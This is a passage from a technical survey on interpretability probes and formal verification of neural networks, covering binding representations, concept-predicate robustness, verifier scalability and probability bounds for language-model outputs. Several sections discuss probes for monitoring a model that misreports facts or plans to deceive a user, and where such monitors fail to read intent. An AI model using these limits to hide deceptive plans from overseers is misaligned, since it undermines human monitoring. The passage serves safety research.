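The matrix $M$ uses only 50 of the 5,120 dimensions in the residual stream. To find them, Feng and colleagues erased the difference between the two pairs' binding vectors, so the model could match people to countries only by chance. They then calculated which small changes to the representations of a name and a country, made together, would restore the right answer. As a causal test, they swapped the values in only these 50 dimensions between two people, and the model swapped the people's countries in its answers. This also worked with a third person, even though they had found the dimensions using texts about two.

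Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple template sentences and then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They compared the probes with asking the model directly. They also repeated both tests after putting the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text. The table shows how often each method got all six propositions right:

| Text | Probes | Asking the model | Probes, with the instruction | Asking the model, with the instruction |
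|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 98% | 7% |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 55% | 4% |
| Spanish translations | 26% | 40% | 24% | 6% |

The instruction changed the model's answers but hardly affected the probes. This is encouraging for monitoring, because the model still represented the facts it misreported. But the probes made at least one mistake in 45% of the stories, and the binding similarity didn't clearly separate the second person from the third in texts about three people.

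The method also can't handle the deception example. It never reads the relation itself. It infers "lives in" from the fact that Peru is a country, so it would probably extract LivesIn(Greg, Peru) from "Greg has never been to Peru" too. And because $M$ is symmetric,

$$d(z_{\text{model}}, z_{\text{user}}) = d(z_{\text{user}}, z_{\text{model}}).$$

The similarity can show that the model and the user belong to the same proposition, but not which of them is deceiving the other.

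### Order of mention

The labels 0 and 1 suggest that models number the pairs in order of appearance. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction that encodes this order. They used texts that describe seven objects in seven boxes (the coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M, and so on). In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the vectors for the boxes lined up along this direction in the order the boxes were mentioned.

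A model could encode the order without using it for binding, so Dai and colleagues tested this by moving the vector for Box Z along this direction. After one step, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone, and after two steps, the map. With further steps, it named later objects, although it sometimes repeated or skipped one. They found similar directions in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

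*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. In longer lists, retrieval by position worked well for entities near the beginning or end of the text but was unreliable in the middle, where the models relied more on two other mechanisms. One uses the identity of the paired entity, and the other points directly to the answer. A predicate based only on the order direction would therefore miss some of the bindings the models use.

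Bindings that change over time cause further problems. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts in which objects move between boxes. Its probes of Llama-3.1-70B show that the vector at the final token doesn't consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. A monitor that reads only this vector could miss a binding that the model can still compute from earlier tokens.

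### A grid of entities and relations

An entity can have several relations. A brush may be manufactured in one country and designed in another, so its position among the entities isn't enough to identify the right country. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) proposes that models use a grid of cells, each identified by one number for the entity and one for the relation. If the brush is the second entity and "designed in" is the second relation, France, where the brush was designed, belongs in cell (2, 2).

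A linear regression predicted both numbers from the vectors at words such as "France". In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a few directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. The vectors formed a grid when plotted along the two main directions.

Several tests suggest that the models use this grid. In one text, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The researchers asked for the word that relates to Jose as Perm relates to Sean, and moved the vector for "Berlin" to different places on the grid. The model favoured the answer "Berlin" most when the vector was in its original cell, and less as the vector moved further away. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions lowered accuracy significantly, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect. When the researchers shifted the relation number of the example in the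 question, the answer from the neighbouring cell became more likely.

The main difficulty for a formal predicate is that the numbers depend on the text. Relation 2 is whichever relation appears second, which could be "designed in" in one text and "born in" in another. Dai and colleagues found that relations with similar meanings get similar positions, so the grid encodes some meaning as well as order. However, a grid fitted to one subject, such as cities, often worked poorly on another until they added a correction calculated from examples of both. They also leave open how the numbering works when something changes role, for example from the entity to the attribute. A predicate for the deception example must handle such a change, since the user is the deceiver in one sentence and the target in the other.

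### The verbalizable workspace

All these probes need examples labelled for each concept or binding. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way to read words directly from the residual stream. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the vector at one token affects the model's final vectors at that token and all later ones. Averaged over 1,000 prompts, the effect at layer $\ell$ is the matrix

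$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t,$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final vectors into word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving along the direction for "trick" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "trick" now or later.

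Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any time. They make up the part of the residual stream called the verbalizable workspace, or J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found that it can reveal reasoning missing from the output. In a model with a trained tendency to write malicious code, for example, the lens returned "secretly" and "trick". This is useful for a safety monitor, but a list of words doesn't show who is tricking whom.

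Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the workspace contains roles. They used three open models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, of which only the last has had instruction tuning. Their 2,400 sentences concerned a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. Each set of four sentences varied the role and the position of one target person independently, as in these sentences about a doctor and a lawyer:

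| Sentence | Doctor's role | Probability of answering "doctor" to "Who treated someone?" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | 99% |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | almost 100% |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | 27% |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | 8% |

They then trained linear probes to read the target's role at the end of the sentence. One probe received the full residual stream, one only its workspace component, and one everything except that component. A fourth received a random subspace with as many dimensions as the workspace component, to check whether having fewer dimensions alone would make a probe do badly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

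| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything except the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The residual stream clearly encodes the role, but the workspace contains no more information about it than a random subspace does. The result was the same with non-linear probes.

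These short sentences may not be a fair test of the workspace. The strongest words the lens found in them were mostly noise and grammatical terms such as "noun" and "Passive". A model has little need to work out who treated whom before anyone asks, whereas a plan to deceive someone might be more prominent there. Dawlah and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to realistic monitoring.

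### Steering and ablation

To test whether the workspace affects binding, Dawlah and colleagues also ran a steering experiment. They pushed the vector for a person, such as the doctor, along a fitted "role direction". On Gemma-3-12B, a push towards "agent" raised the log-odds of the answer "doctor" by 0.94, and a push towards "patient" lowered it by 0.99. A push in a random direction changed it by only 0.01.

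This could mean that the push changes the doctor's role, or just that it makes "doctor" a more likely answer. If it only makes "doctor" more likely, the answer should shift equally whether the doctor is the agent or the patient, and the gap between the two sentences should stay the same. If the push overrides the role, the gap should shrink. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push widened the gap by 0.18. A control push, along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence, changed it by 0.22. The other two models also showed no effect beyond such controls.

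However, this doesn't rule out a role for the workspace in binding. Dawlah and colleagues checked the strength of their editing method by exchanging the workspace components for two words, such as "doctor" and "nurse". The exchange should have raised the probability of the other word by at least 0.05, but raised it by only 0.0001 to 0.0048. The check failed on all three models, so the edits may have been too weak to change the binding. The fitting of the direction is another reason for caution. They averaged the changes that most increased the preference for "doctor" as the answer, over sentences with the doctor in either role, so it isn't surprising that the resulting direction promotes the word rather than the role.

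The ablation experiment instead removed the ten most active workspace directions from the vector at the target person. To check whether any damage was specific to roles, the researchers also tested the model on a recall task, in which it picked the participant who matched a professional cue. The binding-specific loss in the table is the share of the model's margin lost on the role task minus the share lost on the recall task.

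| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Binding-specific loss | Same, for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0% | 76.8% | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.3% | 73.6% | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 99.0% | 74.0% | 0.275 | 0.006 |

Removing the workspace directions clearly damaged binding in Gemma-3-27B-IT, with similar results for two other versions of the lens, but had almost no effect in Qwen3.6-27B. The result for Gemma-3-12B seems inconclusive. Its binding accuracy fell almost as much as Gemma-3-27B-IT's, but Dawlah and colleagues count it with Qwen3.6-27B as showing no binding-specific damage, because its recall accuracy also fell and the two tasks were not equally difficult. Removing the directions at the end of the sentence made almost no difference in any model.

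The workspace can therefore matter for binding in at least one model, even though a probe can't decode the role from it. Both can be true because when "doctor" comes first in the sentence, the vector at that word can't contain the role yet, but the model may need information from that vector to compute the role at later tokens.

### From a role probe to a general predicate

A probe that is 98.9% accurate is a good candidate for the predicate agent(x) only if it also works for any x. Dawlah and colleagues tested this by training probes on two of the three word pairs, such as doctor and nurse or teacher and student, and testing them on the third. At the end of the sentence, accuracy on the full residual stream fell to 28.3%, far below chance, and accuracy on the workspace was 32.0%.

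They attribute this to how they set up the probes, which is plausible because the vector at the end of a sentence describes both people but doesn't show which one the researchers chose as the target. In "The driver paid the passenger", the right label is "agent" if the target is the driver and "patient" if it is the passenger. Within one pair, a probe can learn to detect "the doctor is the agent", but this doesn't help it label drivers. That would explain why the probe fails to transfer, but not why it scores so far below chance. Whatever the cause, the near-perfect probe has learned facts about particular words, so a proof that used it as agent(x) would have no clear meaning for a new word.

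At the target's own token it is clear who x is, and probes on the full residual stream transferred to new pairs with 59.4 to 64.4% accuracy. Probes on the workspace stayed near chance, at 51.0 to 52.4%. Accuracy is low partly because the task is often impossible at this token. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" are identical through the word "doctor", so a left-to-right model produces the same vector there. If the other constructions work the same way, even a perfect probe could reach only about 75%. On Qwen3.6-27B, a probe on a small random subspace transferred better than one on the full residual stream (71.3% against 59.4%), which suggests that the full-stream probe had learned details of its training words.

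A more promising design would give the probe two vectors, one that identifies the person and one from a token after the verb. Binding vectors show that models can represent such a connection independently of the words involved. But the binding vectors Feng and Steinhardt studied connect a person with a country, and nobody has shown that the same vectors distinguish an agent from a patient.

### What a verifier would need

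A relational predicate in a proof needs one definition that works for all fillers, including words the researchers did not use to fit it. Otherwise an engineer would have to prove the property separately for "doctor", "nurse" and every other word, and would have no result for untested words.

There should also be evidence that the model uses the information. Suppose a verifier proves that a model refuses whenever a probe detects "the user plans to deceive the model". If later layers ignore what the probe reads, the refusal must depend on something else, and the proof may hold only because the verifier searched a small region. A good test would swap the role information between two people and check that the model's answers change accordingly, with random directions as a control. Binding vectors and the grid have passed tests like this, but the probes that read roles at the end of the sentence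 haven't been tested this way.

Finally, a solver must be able to handle the predicate. The grid is convenient in this respect. If $w \cdot z + c$ gives the entity number for a word, then "this word belongs to the second entity" can be written as

$$1.5 < w \cdot z + c < 2.5,$$

which is a pair of linear inequalities. Propositional probes are harder to handle. Assigning Peru to Greg rather than Laura requires

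$$z_{\text{Peru}}^\top M z_{\text{Greg}} > z_{\text{Peru}}^\top M z_{\text{Laura}},$$

which multiplies unknown vectors, like the bilinear relation between a pedestrian and a van in the previous section.

Such a condition is still provable in a small enough region. Suppose binding uses only one dimension, where Peru and Greg have values between 0.5 and 1 and Laura has a value between −1 and −0.5. The similarity of Peru and Greg is then at least $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, while that of Peru and Laura is at most $-0.25$, so Peru is always assigned to Greg. If Peru's value could also be negative, Peru could be assigned to Laura instead, and the proof would fail. With 50 dimensions, the solver must bound a sum of 50 such products for each pair, and the bounds become looser.

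Even a predicate that met all these conditions wouldn't be enough to show that a model is planning to deceive someone, because a model processing a novel about a deceptive AI may represent the same roles. To tell the two apart, a monitor would also have to read what Chalmers calls the attitude, and none of the probes described here does that for plans.

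## How stable concept predicates are under perturbation

A concept probe takes its input from the same activations as the rest of the network, so a small change to an image can flip the probe as well as the output. If a network violates the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign", it may have misclassified a stop sign, or it may have classified a round sign correctly while the probe for "octagonal" fired by mistake.

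### Wrong outputs and misfiring probes

Suppose a network has one probe for "red" and one for "octagonal". The rule is

$$\text{red}(x) \wedge \text{octagonal}(x) \Rightarrow \text{stop sign}(x).$$

| Sign in the picture | Probes | Output | Rule | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Both fire | Another sign | Broken | Output |
| Stop sign | Only one fires | Another sign | Holds | Output and probe |
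| Stop sign | Only one fires | Stop sign | Holds | Probe |
| Round red sign | Both fire | Another sign | Broken | Probe |

The rule can fail when the output is right, and it can hold when both the output and a probe are wrong. For small changes to a labelled image, a verifier can separate these cases by checking each probe on its own. The sign in the image stays octagonal, so the probe should keep firing:

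$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon: \quad w \cdot f_{\text{enc}}(x') + b > 0.$$

This is pointwise robustness applied to the probe instead of the class.

### Searching for broken rules

In *Attack logics, not outputs*, a short position paper from October 2025, Dankworth and Schwalbe propose a way to search for images that break such rules. They attach linear probes to the hidden layers of a trained network without changing its weights. They write the property as one or more implications $\alpha \Rightarrow \beta$, where $\alpha$ joins concepts with "and" and $\beta$ joins classes with "or". Fuzzy logic turns the property into a score between 0 and 1, and a standard attack changes the pixels step by step to lower that score.

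Their main result concerns rules with a single class $l$ as the conclusion. To break $\alpha \Rightarrow l$, an image must make $\alpha$ true and $l$ false, so

$$\{\alpha \text{ true and } l \text{ false}\} \subseteq \{l \text{ false}\}.$$

Near a correctly classified stop sign, every violation of the rule is therefore also an ordinary misclassification. Dankworth and Schwalbe expected this to shrink the search and make the resulting images especially efficient for retraining, but they ran no experiments. A smaller set of violations doesn't necessarily make the search faster, since the attack still explores the same pixels and there are fewer violations to find.

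The result also limits what the rule adds to a robustness proof. If a verifier has proved that the output stays "stop sign" throughout a neighbourhood, the rule holds there too. The rule can hold without robustness only if a probe mistakenly stops firing whenever the output is wrong. The rule is more useful over larger scopes that contain many kinds of sign, where nobody would require a constant output.

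An image breaks the reverse rule, "not octagonal implies not stop sign", if the output remains "stop sign" while the octagon probe stops firing. Ordinary attacks can't reveal this kind of failure, which means either that the network doesn't need the shape to recognise the sign or that the probe is fragile.

### The first experiments

In October 2026, Dankworth and Schwalbe, with Mächtle and Eisenbarth, published a longer version of *Attack logics, not outputs*, in which they tested five image networks on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. Octagons and the word "STOP" always occur together on real signs, so a probe trained on real signs could confuse them. To prevent this, they trained the traffic-sign probes on 7,227 generated pictures that combined shapes, colours and symbols freely, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

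The experiment used eight traffic-sign rules, one of which was that a sign is a stop sign exactly when it is octagonal, is red and has the stop lettering. The table shows the share of rules that held before and during an attack on them. It also shows the F1 scores of two probes on unaltered pictures, where 1 means no missed or false detections.

| Network | Rules that held, original images | Rules that held, under attack | F1, "octagonal" | F1, stop lettering |
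|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 93.7% | 21.2% | 0.988 | 0.596 |
| M3 | 93.8% | 85.0% | 0.997 | 0.653 |
| ResNet-8 | 94.1% | 60.6% | 0.999 | 0.457 |
| Vision transformer | 82.7% | 27.2% | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| VGG-16 | 91.0% | 87.9% | 1.000 | 0.904 |

On LeNet-5, the average attacked image broke 6.3 of the eight rules. The network outputs only one class, so at most one of these rules can break because the probes did not detect all the concepts of the predicted class. The other five or more broke because the probes detected all the concepts of a sign that the network did not predict. No real sign fits that many descriptions at once, so the attack worked mainly by making the probes detect concepts that were not there. However, it could change each pixel by up to 0.3, far more than most robustness proofs allow.

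A probe's accuracy on ordinary pictures also does not reliably predict its stability. All five octagon probes had nearly perfect accuracy, yet the share of rules that held under attack ranged from 21% to 88%.

Dankworth and colleagues then retrained the networks on the attacked images without updating the probes. In VGG-16, the F1 score for stop lettering fell from 0.904 to 0.018, and the score for "octagonal" fell from 1.000 to 0.635. Yet the share of rules that held on the original images rose from 91.0% to 95.6%. Broken probes can produce such a score. If the probes never detected all of a sign's concepts together, each rule would fail only on pictures of its own sign. If the eight signs covered by the rules made up a third of the pictures, about $1 - \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac18 \approx 96\%$ of the rules would still hold. The researchers warn of this effect and therefore don't use rule compliance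 as their main measure. To verify a network with probes, developers have to retrain and retest them whenever they retrain the network.

One of the eight rules is wrong. Under this rule, a sign means "no entry" exactly when it is round and white with a red border, but a 30 km/h sign also fits that description. A network and probes that handle the speed limit sign correctly will break the rule.

The experiments only partly support the hopes expressed in 2025. The researchers gave some networks a shortcut by pasting a small rectangle, coloured by class, into each training picture. Retraining on rule violations then gave three of the five networks F1 scores 0.005 to 0.020 higher than retraining on ordinary attacks did. But it often protected less well against ordinary attacks. For example, the vision transformer's F1 score on attacked traffic signs was 0.689 after retraining on rule violations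 and 0.866 after retraining on ordinary attacks.

The researchers did not report how long the searches took. In another experiment, they randomly rewrote C code without changing what it does, then gave it to a language model that detects vulnerabilities. On average, 27,032 rewrites per run changed the model's answer, but only 2,536 changed whether a memory-safety rule held. This suggests that a random search would take longer to find a rule violation than a changed answer.

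### Does an explicit concept layer help?

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts first and then computes the class from those concepts alone. This avoids one weakness of probes, which may detect information the network never uses. Perturbing the image can still change the concept scores.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with a concept bottleneck version of the same network. They used pictures from generative models trained on 200 bird species and on RIVAL10. They altered the pictures in two ways, by adding noise of length $\varepsilon$ to the generator's latent vector or by flipping some of the concepts in a concept layer inside the generator. The table shows how often each model's prediction changed:

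| Change | Birds, standard | Birds, bottleneck | RIVAL10, standard | RIVAL10, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Latent noise, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |

The bottleneck was slightly less stable on birds, but only the difference for five flipped concepts remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. A changed prediction also isn't always a mistake, because the bird generator has only 15 concepts and flipping five of them may well produce a different species.

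On RIVAL10, the predicted class was much more stable than the concepts. At $\varepsilon = 0.8$, an average of 8.4 of the generator's 18 concepts changed, but only 0.02% of predictions did. A proof that the predicted class stays the same therefore gives little assurance that the concepts do.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the bird classifiers. At strength 0.01, the bottleneck model was more accurate than the standard model after an attack on the latent vector (37.5% of pictures correct, compared with 29.5%), but less accurate after an attack on the concepts (60.5%, compared with 72%).

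They suggest that bottlenecks are particularly useful when the classes are similar, but their results depend on the network. After they added ten similar classes to RIVAL10, latent noise of $\varepsilon = 0.3$ in ResNet-50 changed 6.1% of the bottleneck's predictions and 8.0% of the standard model's. In DenseNet-161, it changed more of the bottleneck's predictions (10.0%) than the standard model's (6.7%). An engineer therefore still has to test whether a bottleneck's concepts are stable.

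### Certificates from random noise

Zhang and colleagues also used randomized smoothing, which gives a guarantee without analysing the network's weights. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that it works with any classifier without modification. It replaces the classifier $f$ with a smoothed version that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most frequent class:

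$$\hat f(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_y \; P\big(f(x + \delta) = y\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose the top class $A$ has probability $p_A$ under this noise. If someone moves the input by a distance $r$, the noisy copies move with it, but most of them still fall in the same area as before. The probability of $A$ can't fall below

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\big),$$

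where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. The same reasoning limits how far the runner-up's probability $p_B$ can rise. The top class therefore stays ahead for every change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.128.

The exact probabilities are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues estimated them from 1,000 noisy copies and used cautious bounds. Each certificate has at most a 5% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. This is weaker than a result from a sound verifier, which allows no such error. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a car relying on it would have to run its network many times for each decision.

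In this study, $x$ is the generator's latent vector, so the guarantee covers only generated pictures. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the average certified radius on birds was 0.103 for the standard model and 0.092 for the bottleneck. On RIVAL10, both reached 0.246. That is close to the test's maximum, because with 1,000 copies and ten classes, the certified radius can't exceed about $2.5\sigma$ even if the model classifies every copy the same way. We therefore can't tell from the RIVAL10 result which model is more robust.

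Smoothing also works for concept flips. Suppose each concept flips at random with probability 0.1. A concept keeps its original value in 90% of the copies, but in only 10% if an attacker flips it first. In the worst case, the top class wins every copy with the original value and only some of the others. To keep a majority after the attack, it must win more than four ninths of those others, since $0.1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac49 = 0.5$. So before the attack, it must win more than $0.9 + 0.1 \times \tfrac49 \approx 94.4\%$ of all copies.

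At a flip probability of 0.1, almost no bird picture had a certificate for even one flip. The average certified number of flips was 0.002 for the standard model and 0.001 for the bottleneck, compared with 1.83 and 1.82 on RIVAL10.

These certificates concern the predicted class. A probe is also a classifier, with classes "present" and "absent", so the same calculation could certify that a smoothed "octagonal" predicate stays true.

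### Edits that keep a requirement true

SeFaR edits only features that are irrelevant to the requirement. Mozumder and colleagues write the requirement as $\varphi_x(x) \Rightarrow \varphi_y(N(x))$, where $N$ is the network. If $\Delta(x, f)$ is the image after an edit to such a feature $f$, they require

$$\big(\varphi_x(x) \Rightarrow \varphi_y(N(x))\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\varphi_x(\Delta(x,f)) \Rightarrow \varphi_y(N(\Delta(x,f)))\big).$$

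If the network meets a requirement on the original image, it should also meet it on the edited one. The experiments used 100 starting images per requirement, with ten edits of each image per feature. The driving network was trained in a simulator, and the starting images for its tests came from generative models.

| Requirement | Edit | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Don't accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres in the same lane | Vehicle made green | 39.7% |
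| | Vehicle changed to a green truck | 25.5% |
| | Vehicle made blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle changed to a truck | 10.5% |
| Don't steer left in the leftmost lane outside an intersection | Background changed | 90.3% |
| | Lighting changed | 29.1% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm added | 2.4% |

On average, 16.3% of the tests failed. This overstates the typical failure rate, because Mozumder and colleagues had dropped several combinations of requirement and feature that produced no failures at first. The rate for backgrounds may also be high because the edits are meant to look photorealistic, so a new background could make a picture look unlike the simulator images the network was trained on.

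The tests are valid only if the edits preserve the precondition. According to separate classifiers, 91.3% of the edited driving images still met it, but these classifiers were only 94.5% accurate on average. The invalid tests are probably too few to explain the failures with green vehicles. SeFaR therefore gives good evidence of faulty outputs, but it doesn't test whether the network's internal concepts are stable.

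### What a failed search shows

SeFaR found no failures for strong winds or sun glare on Mars. If the 100 starting images are a random sample, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of similar images would produce a failure in ten such edits. The bound applies only to images from the same source and edits by the same model. A gradient-based attack doesn't provide this bound, because it doesn't sample images at random.

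Attacks can also miss counterexamples that are known to exist. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes networks trained to contain counterexamples that strong attacks fail to find. Of its 26 networks, 22 had at least seven such counterexamples. These counterexamples tend to lie very close to the decision boundary, which makes them hard to find. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the contest included problems of this kind to catch faulty verifiers. Every property in that benchmark is false, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug.

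A sound proof rules out counterexamples throughout its scope, but a search that finds none may have missed some because of its method, time limit or settings. A counterexample disproves the property whichever method finds it. If the property is about concepts, though, someone still has to look at the image to decide whether the output, the probe or the rule is wrong.

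## Formal guarantees for large language models and what they cover

Sound proofs exist so far only for networks much smaller than a language model. Most researchers who want guarantees for language models therefore fix a prompt and bound the probabilities of the model's responses, instead of proving something about a set of inputs.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The 2026 verification contest had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. As in 2025, the largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its 18 problems involve changes to only a single pixel. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the language models discussed below, has about 500 times as many parameters.

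Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, as the results in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* illustrate. The table shows how many problems the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled with a proof or a valid counterexample:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Rules about two aircraft | 186 | 100% |
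| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Same class throughout a box | 1,080 | 100% |
| Picture generator with distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Estimate matches requested distance | 21 | 100% |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | Bounded error, monotonicity | 194 | 100% |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | Robustness | 180 | 85.0% |
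| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Robustness | 200 | 64.5% |

When a network has five inputs, a tool can cut the input set into small pieces and bound the network's output on each one. Cutting each of 3,072 inputs in half would give $2^{3072}$ pieces, so the tool has to split on neurons instead. The CIFAR-100 figure somewhat understates what tools can verify, because the benchmark's designers removed most of the images that a simple method could verify.

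Most of these properties concern robustness or ranges of measurements. A benchmark based on a simplified version of the object detector YOLO comes closer to a claim about objects, because it requires at least one predicted box to keep the right class when the pixels change slightly. This property covers the detection of a single object but not relations between objects.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 problems, and on 14% for one network. That network sorted small photographs into ten classes with 85% accuracy, and the tool could certify 60% of the photographs at $\varepsilon = 2/255$. Networks trained for $\varepsilon = 8/255$ were only about 57% accurate.

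Verifiers have become easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code to write vibecheck in two months, and vibecheck came second in 2026. But it mostly combines known bounding methods, so it faces the same obstacles as other tools.

### Why the worst cases are hard

One of the contest's benchmarks turns 3-SAT instances into networks, which illustrates why exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or".

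A construction of the same size as the benchmark's works as follows. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" becomes the neuron $\max(0,\, c - a - b)$, which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is

$$y_1 = 1 - \text{the sum of all clause neurons},$$

so it equals 1 exactly when every clause is true. The inputs may also be fractions, and a second output detects these:

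$$y_2 = \sum_i \big( \max(0, x_i) - \max(0,\, 2x_i - 1) \big).$$

Each term is 0 when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The claim "no input gives $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$" is therefore true exactly when the clauses have no solution. A verifier that decides all such claims in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

This result is about the hardest cases, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. The 100 networks in this benchmark encode formulas with up to 100 variables, and three tools settled all of the networks in 2025. The unsound tool SobolBox settled 10 and received 33 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

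### Why attention layers loosen the bounds

Language models are harder to verify than most image classifiers because of their attention layers as well as their size. For token $i$, an attention layer compares a query vector $q_i$ with a key vector $k_j$ for each token $j$ that the model can see. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the value vectors $v_j$. Leaving out a constant scaling factor,

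$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j.$$

In a ReLU network, the verifier only has to multiply unknown values by fixed weights. In a transformer, the queries, keys and values all depend on the input, so each attention layer multiplies unknown values together twice, with exponentials and a division in between.

Suppose a change $x$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ gives a query of $1 + x$ and a key of $1 - x$. The score is their product, $1 - x^2$, which lies between 0.75 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats the query and key as if they varied independently, so it bounds the score between 0.25 and 2.25. If the only other token has a score of 1, the true attention weight lies between 0.44 and 0.50, but the computed bounds are 0.32 and 0.78, and the next layer starts from these looser bounds.

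Linear bounds are tighter, but splitting the input range can't make them exact for a product or an exponential, as it does for a ReLU. A ReLU is a straight line on each half of the split, while a product or an exponential is still curved, so the tool has to keep splitting.

The contest's vision transformers are correspondingly small, with two or three layers, at most 76,000 parameters, and about 60% accuracy on ten classes of small photographs. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear function after training. Llama-3.3-70B has roughly 900,000 times as many parameters as the larger of these transformers.

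### BEAVER: bounding the probability of a bad response

Text generation is also hard to verify because the model picks each token at random from a distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, point out that existing verifiers can't handle this repeated random sampling. Their method runs the model on one fixed prompt and explores the tree of possible responses instead of analysing the weights, so the attention layers don't loosen the bounds.

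The probability of a response $t_1 \dots t_n$ to a prompt $p$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\mu_p(t_1 \dots t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid p,\, t_1 \dots t_{i-1}).$$

BEAVER bounds the total probability $P$ of all acceptable responses, using a deterministic program, the oracle, to check whether a complete response is acceptable. The lower bound is the total probability of the responses the oracle has accepted so far, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those it has rejected. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved text. If the text is a complete response, the oracle checks it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

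Suppose a response starts with "Sorry" with probability 0.6, with a leaked email address with probability 0.3, and with something else with probability 0.1. After "Sorry" the model stops with probability 0.9, so the harmless one-word response has probability $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$. After the address it stops with probability 0.8, so the response containing only the address, which is a violation, has probability $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. After three runs of the model, the probability of an acceptable response must lie between 0.54 and $1 - 0.24 = 0.76$, and the gap of 0.22 is the total probability of responses not yet resolved.

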